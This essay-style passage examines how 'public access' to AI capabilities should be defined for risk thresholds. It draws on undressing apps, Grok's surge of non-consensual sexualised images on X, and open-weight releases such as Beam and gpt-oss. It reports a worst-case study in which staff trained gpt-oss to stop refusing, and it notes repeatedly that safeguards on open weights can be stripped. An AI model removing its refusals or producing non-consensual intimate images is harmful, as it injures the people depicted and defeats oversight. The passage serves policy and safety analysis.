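Cost matters most for scams that criminals repeat thousands of times. Suppose one call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $500, so the average call earns 50 cents. If a human caller costs $2 per call, 10,000 calls lose $15,000. If an AI system makes each call for 10 cents, the same 10,000 calls make a profit of $4,000. The scam becomes profitable once a call costs less than 50 cents, so a limit of $100 would miss the change.

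If the cost fell further, to one cent per call, the profit on those 10,000 calls would rise only to $4,900. But calling people who are much less likely to fall for the scam would also become profitable, so the number of calls could keep growing.

The number of *people* who can afford a capability can't keep growing in this way. If 90% of adults can already afford one use, making it free adds at most the remaining 10%. If a definition is meant to count the people who can use a capability, price should therefore carry little weight once it is low. A definition meant to catch mass fraud should include the cost per attempt.

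Price also matters little when another barrier stops people. For a fraudster hoping to steal $1 million from one company, it hardly matters whether the voice clone costs $5 or $500. The fraud's success depends more on whether an employee calls back on a known number before sending the money. Active Site's novices paid nothing for their models or laboratory, and nearly all still failed. Because a free model doesn't make up for a missing skill, FIDO's rule of classifying an attack by its hardest requirement suits such cases better than adding up points.

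## Ready-made tools, tested on face swaps and undressing apps

A ready-made tool is an app, bot or website that lets people use a model without technical skill. Face-swap tools put one person's face on another's body, in a picture or live on a video call. Undressing apps, or "nudify" apps, turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, nearly always without their consent.

### From research code to a social network

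An image model can pass through several stages after its developers finish it.

| Stage | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|
| Research code | Get the code running, and often train the model |
| Downloadable model | Install it on a powerful enough computer, and adapt it to the task |
| Downloadable variant, already adapted | Install it |
| App, website or bot | Upload a photograph, and perhaps pay |
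| Feature of a social network | Reply to someone's post |

At each stage, someone else has already done the work that used to stop most people, and that work needed doing only once. The underlying model can be the same throughout.

Even with an app, a user has to find the tool, get a photograph of the target, make the image in private and post it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that a chatbot built into a social network can combine these four steps into one. The photograph is often on the network already, and the chatbot's reply publishes the result.

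A definition of public access based on a model's release date leaves out later increases in how many people can use the model. Suppose 20,000 people in a country can use a model when its developer publishes the weights in January, and an app lets 20 million people use it from October. The definition would count the January release but not the thousandfold increase in October.

### Counting downloadable variants

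Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied the stage between the bare model and the app. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, they looked at variants of open image models that people had adapted to produce pictures of a particular person and posted for others to download.

Researchers counted 34,439 variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" on one large model-sharing site, with 14.9 million downloads in total since November 2022. The tag is a fairly good guide, because an initial look showed that almost all of these variants were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. But the count leaves out untagged variants and any that people share privately. Downloads also don't measure how many people use the variants or how many images they make, since one person can download hundreds of variants and one download can produce any number of images.

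Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families on that site and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were for making images of identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous. One person with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The number of variants intended for sexual images is less certain. Only 14.5% of those in the larger count were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". However, the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to be discreet, and a variant that can produce a portrait may also be able to produce a nude.

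Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes, according to creators' descriptions and online tutorials. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test this themselves, for ethical reasons. The 15-minute figure is for a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is more than most home computers have.

Most users didn't need to make an adapted image model themselves. All the "Celebrity" variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975 of them, and they averaged more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. A survey of how many people have the skill to adapt an image model would therefore be a poor guide to how many can use an adapted one.

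A new model's release can still mark a real change in access, though access can also change at other times. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, when a better open image model came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites the site's May 2025 ban on content depicting real people. The ban made the variants harder to find, but existing copies still worked.

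### Undressing sites

Undressing sites have had large audiences for years. In September 2023, 24 million people visited them, according to figures from the analysis company Graphika reported in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023). In October 2025, ten of the most popular sites had more than 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The two totals can't be compared directly, because Graphika counted people rather than visits and covered a different set of sites.

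The sites run much like other online businesses. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes services that sell credits for generating images, claim to accept several payment methods and pay commission to people who bring in customers. One service says its partners have earned $2.6 million this way, but Graphika couldn't verify that. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025, so people who had never heard of these tools could come across them while using social media.

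None of this shows how many images the sites produce. Some visitors leave without making any, and others make dozens.

### Live face swaps for fraud

Criminals can buy face swapping as a service too. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) describes a now-closed market on the messaging app Telegram where merchants sold software for changing one's face and voice during video calls with victims. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that sellers of scam technology of all kinds took at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024. It estimated that the income of those selling AI services grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. That rate multiplies income by 20 each year, or by 8,000 over three years, which mostly shows that there was almost no such income in 2021.

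The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analyzed 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person convincingly in real time. The best tool a fraudster can buy matters more for defining access than the average one.

These services are hard to classify as "public" or "restricted". They do almost no vetting, but a buyer has to know where to look and whom to trust. Closing a market makes this harder for a while, but when an earlier market shut down, its merchants quickly moved to others, according to the analysis company Elliptic in Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*.

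### Grok on X

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of its social network X edit images with its chatbot, Grok. Anyone could reply to a post with a request, and Grok would publish the edited picture in the same thread. The feature was free, with daily limits. On 31 December Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok, and requests to undress women, and some children, rose sharply.

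X responded on 8 or 9 January by limiting image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which also applied to subscribers, according to DW. These two steps are close to a natural experiment on whether a paywall or a capability block reduces misuse more.

The starting point is reasonably well documented. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analyses a sample for AI Forensics, another nonprofit. *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

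| Who counted | Period | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | AI models classified 525,000 images, and people checked some | At least 41% of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children, or about 3 million |
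| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model classified 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images that Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour |

The Times' figure works out at about 8,300 images an hour, fairly close to Oh's. Indicator reported a much lower estimate from the detection company Copyleaks, of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the day the surge began. Copyleaks described this estimate as conservative, and it covered only the images the company had observed.

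The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because they use different definitions. The larger one includes men and children, as well as any picture of a person in swimwear. Neither estimate shows whether the people pictured consented, and some people presumably asked Grok to edit photographs of themselves.

The center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

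### What the payment wall changed

The number of images fell as soon as the payment wall was introduced, and Conger and colleagues report that the reduction was significant. The Gentle Light, a website that summarises news, reports that Oh counted roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour after the change. That would be a fall of 78%, but the count is secondhand and deserves less weight than her earlier one.

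The kind of image changed as well. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its capability block only on 14 January, so the payment wall might explain the drop.

But a payment wall wouldn't necessarily change the share of images that show people in minimal attire. Suppose Grok makes 500,000 images a day, half of them of people in minimal attire, and the wall keeps out nine users in ten. If subscribers ask for the same things as everyone else, Grok now makes 50,000 images a day, and the share is still half. For it to fall below 10%, either subscribers must want very different pictures or Grok must have started refusing requests. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had installed some safeguards, which seems more likely. If so,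 X had begun to block the capability before it said so, and the effects of the payment wall and the safeguards overlap.

Factors other than the paywall may also explain part of the fall in volume. The craze might have faded anyway, and new government investigations may have scared some users off. Others could switch to tools the paywall didn't cover, and counts of Grok's public replies would miss them. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still made images for free. Gold's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* reported that the paywall covered only one of the ways to edit images on X itself.

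A subscription cost as little as $8 a month, or one cent per image for a person who made 800 images in that time. Critics called the paywall the "monetization of abuse", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. The paywall also worked as a weak identity check, since only people who had given X their account and payment details could use the feature, as Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* also objects to the monetisation but argues that payment records could help track offenders.

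### What the capability block changed

About a week after X announced the block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made some pictures only slightly less revealing. The best later evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues, who sampled two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, of which the researchers could analyse 50,041.

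An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all conversations in the full set. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The figures of 53% in December, under 10% in mid-January and 3% by March measure different things, so they don't show that the block became more effective over time. AI Forensics counted any person in minimal attire, including invented people and willing ones, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend.

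Another comparison suggests that image-making on X had shrunk a lot. According to Bouchaud, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. Not every request produces an image, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a tenfold difference. The payment wall and the block could both have contributed.

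The block clearly did not stop all the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth, or about 34 each. By then only subscribers were supposed to get images from Grok's account, so X presumably had payment details for these nine people. This weakens the argument that a payment wall deters abuse by making people traceable, because it can do so only if the company checks its records and closes accounts.

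The block was also hard to write, because many requests were for small changes that look harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues argue that a filter has to check the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the result.

Grok was less restricted outside X's public threads. In January AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. In February Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after the new limits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised fakes of famous women were still on Grok's website in June and disappeared after journalists asked about them.

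Whether the capability was public in late January therefore depended on where a person used Grok, since it was mostly blocked on X but not on Grok's own site. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, identifies three variants of the service and notes that X had assessed none of them in its annual risk reports to EU regulators.

### Did the platform matter more than the technology?

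Undressing tools had been easy to use for years before Grok could edit images, so one could argue that the surge came from X putting the tool in front of a huge audience and publishing the results, rather than from access to the technology. Nolan (2026) reports that five other leading sites averaged 79 such images an hour, against Grok's 6,700. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

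The comparison with other sites probably exaggerates the difference. Grok posted its images in public, where Oh could count them, but people who use undressing sites mostly keep the results or share them privately. Grok was making about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and the ten popular sites that Indicator tracked together had about 320,000 visits a day. Nobody outside these businesses knows how many images those visits produced. If one visit in ten led to one image, Grok made about six times as many images as the sites, but if every visit did, the sites made more than Grok.

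The timing is better evidence that the platform mattered. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts on 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise. There is no sign that the model became more capable that day. The same people could use the same feature under the same limits, but now they had seen others use it. No definition of access would capture this change, because access stayed the same while more people wanted to use the tool or thought of using it.

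Still, integration can't be the whole explanation, because Grok stayed on X after 14 January, with the same audience and public replies, and the share of images showing people in minimal attire was much lower than before. The platform amplified whatever the model would produce. It also makes little sense to treat integration as separate from access, since finding a tool, uploading a photograph and posting the result are barriers too, and X removed them. A definition based only on whether a capable tool exists would have given the same answer in 2023 as in January 2026.

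### App stores and new laws

Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Removal would have stopped new installations on iPhones but left the website, X and existing copies of the app in place.

The Philippines and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether and lifted the blocks after X announced its restrictions, according to Reuters. X also said it would stop all users from making images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal, so the same request could succeed in one country and fail in another.

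Laws have had less effect on communities that have their own tools. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make these images. It found that a new US regulation had not suppressed activity there.

The EU's AI Act has banned undressing systems since 2 December 2026, too recently for there to be any evidence of the ban's effects. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems from which such images are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" because they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards.

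| System | Does the ban seem to apply? |
|---|---|
| An undressing app | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Grok on X as it was in early January | Probably, because users could easily get such images |
| A hosted image model that reliably refuses | Probably not |
| An app built on an open image model, with filters that users can remove | Unclear |

Unlike a release date, the result of this test can change when a company adds or removes safeguards, even if the weights stay the same. The result is harder to check than a date, because regulators and courts have to decide what counts as reasonable and effective. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when the Commission's investigation of Grok under existing law, which began in January, was still open in December.

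The last row of the table is the hardest. If a safeguard must still work after users modify the software, hardly any system built on an open image model could comply. If it only has to work as supplied, a developer could comply with a filter that users can switch off, and someone else could build an undressing app from the same model. The ban would apply to that app, but the regulator would have to find its maker.

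## What counts as already public: the baseline for added risk

To estimate how much harm a model could add, a company has to choose a baseline, meaning the tools and information it assumes people already have without the model. Most misuse thresholds depend on how much a model helps relative to some baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices try a difficult biology task, and 100 succeed with a new model. The company must add safeguards if the model at least doubles the number who succeed.

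| What the novices would otherwise have | Successes without the new model | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 20 | 5 times |
| Today's internet, without AI | 40 | 2.5 times |
| The best model already public | 90 | 1.1 times |

The company has to act under the first two baselines but not under the third, although the new model is the same in every row.

### Fixed and moving baselines

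OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI applies a similar test when it chooses which dangers to track: the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Anthropic's initial assessments used 2023 instead, according to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By 2023 people could already ask GPT-4 for help, so the later date makes a new model's contribution look smaller.

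A fixed baseline of 2021 doesn't change when a competitor releases a dangerous model, but trials can no longer reproduce the conditions of that year. Search engines now give AI-written answers, and most trial volunteers have used chatbots. Other technology changes too. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, more novices will succeed with or without AI, and a simple comparison with 2021 would count the whole improvement as the model's effect.

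Control groups in biology trials usually get the second baseline, the internet without AI. That baseline changes slowly as people publish more. The third, the best comparable public model, can change overnight, as the cut-off in the repealed 4E091 export rule would have.

Some thresholds have no baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This applies even if other models can do the same. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out capabilities at this level.

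### The exclusion in California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, uses a version of the second baseline. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

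The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in a "substantially similar form", from something that isn't a foundation model. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A company therefore can't exclude a risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

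| Where else people can find the information | Does the exclusion seem to apply? |
|---|---|
| A textbook in public libraries | Yes |
| A rival's chatbot or open-weight model | No |
| Forty papers that nobody has put together | Unclear, because the form may be too different |
| A public website that someone filled with a chatbot's answers | Unclear |
| A public model trained only on DNA sequences | Possibly, because it may not be a foundation model |

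It is hard to decide whether a website that contains a chatbot's answers should count as a separate source. If it does, someone can reduce the added risk that the law counts by posting the chatbot's answers online. If it doesn't, companies have to find out who or what wrote each page.

The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to a break-in that a model carries out by itself, even if the method is in a textbook. It probably doesn't cover much personal coaching either, since people can't look up what went wrong in their own experiments.

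### Beam and its "Limited" rating

Reflection AI, a US company, published the weights of its first open model, Beam, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The company had rated Beam's risk "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says a Limited model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and doesn't materially expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

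Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models on four tests of biological knowledge:

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

The pathogen test has 100 questions on practical work with viruses that experts consider possible weapons. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The 31% reference is higher than the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

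All 13 models beat that reference, and the lowest scored 48.3%, which shows that at least 13 open models know more than most experts do about the topics on the test. Beam only narrowly beat GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7%, and three other models, which scored 60%. On a 100-question test, a one-point difference is well within chance, so Beam's lead doesn't show that it knows the most about pathogens.

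Beam did worse on two tasks in which models design DNA sequences with software tools, ranking 11th in both. It refused more high-risk biology requests than most models, declining 64.6% while ten of the others declined 35.9% or fewer.

### The trial against Kimi K3

Reflection also ran a small trial to find out whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, an open model already available. An outside firm recruited people with no science or engineering background and no education beyond undergraduate level. One person dropped out, leaving ten with each model. Participants didn't know which model they had.

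Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded each plan on 14 weighted elements, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

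One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant, that the trial covered a single pathogen, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial can't show even that. It had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet or over the tools of 2021. Ten people is also a very small sample. If 26% of all such novices could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05). The participants also resembled the accountant whom OpenAI's definition of a novice leaves out, and a biology student might have got much further.

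Refusals may explain part of Beam's low score. On Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63% for Kimi K3. Any advantage from refusals would disappear once someone modified the published weights to remove them.

### What a fixed baseline would have implied

Under a 2021 baseline, the comparison with Kimi K3 would have been irrelevant, because Kimi K3 didn't exist then. Reflection would have needed to show that Beam gives novices little meaningful help compared with having no AI.

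Beam might still have passed. High test scores don't prove that a model helps people in a laboratory, and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. But Beam is newer than those models, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly helped novices with written problems. The test scores and the 20-person trial couldn't have ruled out a High rating under OpenAI's definition.

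The difference matters for an open model. OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model it rates High. If users can remove those safeguards, that rating may in practice mean keeping the weights private. Under its baseline, Reflection could publish Beam without settling how much the model helps users compared with having no AI.

SB 53 may not have applied to Beam. The model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, and Reflection initially trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per active parameter per token, that initial training took about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the law's threshold. Later training also counts toward the threshold, so the total is higher.

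### The earlier case of gpt-oss

OpenAI had used similar reasoning a year earlier, before it published the weights of gpt-oss, but it also checked that model against an absolute standard. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time.

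First they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero. Then they trained it further on biology problems and web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges. They compared the results with two baselines:

- **A closed model below the High threshold.** The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly all the company's biology and hacking tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.
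- **The best open models.** The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, but not by much. Without the extra training or browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

The second comparison was slightly skewed against gpt-oss. The researchers didn't give the other open models the same malicious training, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores.

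Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added only a small marginal risk. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without a clear jump at any one release, and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Beam's Limited rating depends much more on the comparison with other open models.

### The ratchet objection

The warning can be set out as an argument with four premises:

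1. A developer may release a model if it adds little risk beyond the best comparable model already public.
2. The released model then becomes part of what is public.
3. The next developer compares its own model with this higher baseline.
4. Nothing limits the total of all the small increases.

A series of releases can therefore reach any level of risk without any one of them breaking the rule. If each release may add a tenth to the existing risk, eight releases can more than double it (1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.1), and 25 can raise it more than tenfold. That many releases needn't take long, given that Reflection found 12 open models to compare with Beam.

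The usual defence of the first premise is that each decision is correct on its own. If a terrorist can already download Kimi K3, keeping Beam private won't stop them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives three conditions for this reasoning to hold when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's. Malicious users must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The brief considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

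The third condition looks doubtful for open releases as well. Beam came first on the pathogen test but 11th on the design tasks, so someone could use it for some questions and a different model for the rest. Testing each model separately would miss what that person could do with both.

Williams and colleagues also draw an analogy with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Similarly, every developer in a series can truthfully say "it was already public", but this is still a poor excuse for the series as a whole.

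The second premise holds firmly for open weights but less well for hosted models, whose providers can repair their safeguards. This makes part of Reflection's framework hard to defend. For hacking, the framework rates a model Critical only if its decisive contribution wouldn't have been possible with a released open model or with "a frontier model without robust mitigations", so a temporary weakness in a rival's hosted chatbot could help justify a permanent release.

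A stricter rule, under which no new model may exceed the baseline at all, would in theory block the third premise and stop the ratchet. But the tests are too imprecise for this to work in practice, because a developer can often describe a model that is really three points better as equal. Beam set a new record on the pathogen test by 0.3 points, and Reflection reasonably treated that as no change.

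The fourth premise is the easiest to remove. A ceiling on absolute risk would stop the series at some point, however small the next step was. But it works only if every developer respects it. Once one developer publishes a model above the ceiling, the others are at a disadvantage if they stay below it, while attackers use the model that is already out. The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection to fixed standards and thinks companies may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide or international rules. I find the ratchet argument convincing as a case for such rules, but less so as a criticism of any single company.

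### What company policies allow

By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, or appeared to. The table lists the rules as of that month.

| Company | How other models or tools affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
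| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may lower security for a model that isn't meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the harm wouldn't happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models |
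| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

OpenAI and Anthropic combined both kinds of baseline. Each used a fixed date to help determine whether a model was dangerous, but a rival's behaviour could change how the company responded. A model could therefore stay above OpenAI's High threshold while OpenAI required weaker safeguards for it than before.

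OpenAI attached conditions to this. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these checks reliably. A company would have to measure a rival's capabilities, find out what safeguards the rival has, and estimate the effect of weakening its own. Companies struggle to measure capabilities even in their own models. The checks are easier when the rival's model is open, because anyone can test it and remove its refusals. An open release is therefore probably the most likely trigger for these clauses.

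The brief describes two ways standards could fall. One reckless developer could prompt all the others to weaken their safeguards at once, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version "risk creep". It suggests developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to compare. That would reduce secrecy, but the baseline would still shift as the norm changed. All six companies in the table are members of the forum and have an interest in keeping the rules flexible.

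### How long gating keeps a capability from the public

Once an open model catches up with a restricted one, the restrictions no longer keep the capability from the public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, puts the delay at "only a few months". The delay was similar for biology in the gpt-oss study, where the altered gpt-oss performed about as well on four outside tests as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

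The lag varies by task, and models that are close in general ability can be far apart in hacking or virology. It also depends on which open models one counts. Meta released an even larger open model the day before Beam, but Marshall reports that neither matched the best Chinese models on a common test of command-line tasks. A baseline of only American models would therefore have been too low.

A hosted model's capability stays restricted until an open model matches it, someone finds a lasting way around the safeguards, or the weights leak, whichever happens first. If an open model will catch up in six months, safeguards that could last five years will restrict the capability for only six months. The developer can also loosen its safeguards because an open model has caught up, as under Anthropic's rules on which software flaws Fable 5 may help find.

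A six-month delay can still be valuable, because software companies can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccine factories or laws on DNA screening, usually take years, so the same delay is worth much less there.

Developers of open models can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Unlike a filter on a company's servers, this still has some effect after people download the weights, although they can train the knowledge back in. The results so far are modest. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Reflection removed malware and collections of exploits from Beam's training data, but Beam still outperformed every other Western open model it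 was compared with on 50 hacking challenges.

A model with published weights may still be too large to run on a home computer. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 250 gigabytes, so they need 11 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller version of gpt-oss has about 20 billion parameters and needs around 10 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits on one card. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

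If the memory needed for Beam's level of ability halves every six months, a model that capable would fit on a single 24-gigabyte card after about 20 months. If each halving takes a year, it would take nearly three and a half years. The capability is public at the start of that period if the definition is based on published weights, but only at the end if it is based on what people can run at home. In the meantime, people can rent the hardware or use a hosted copy.
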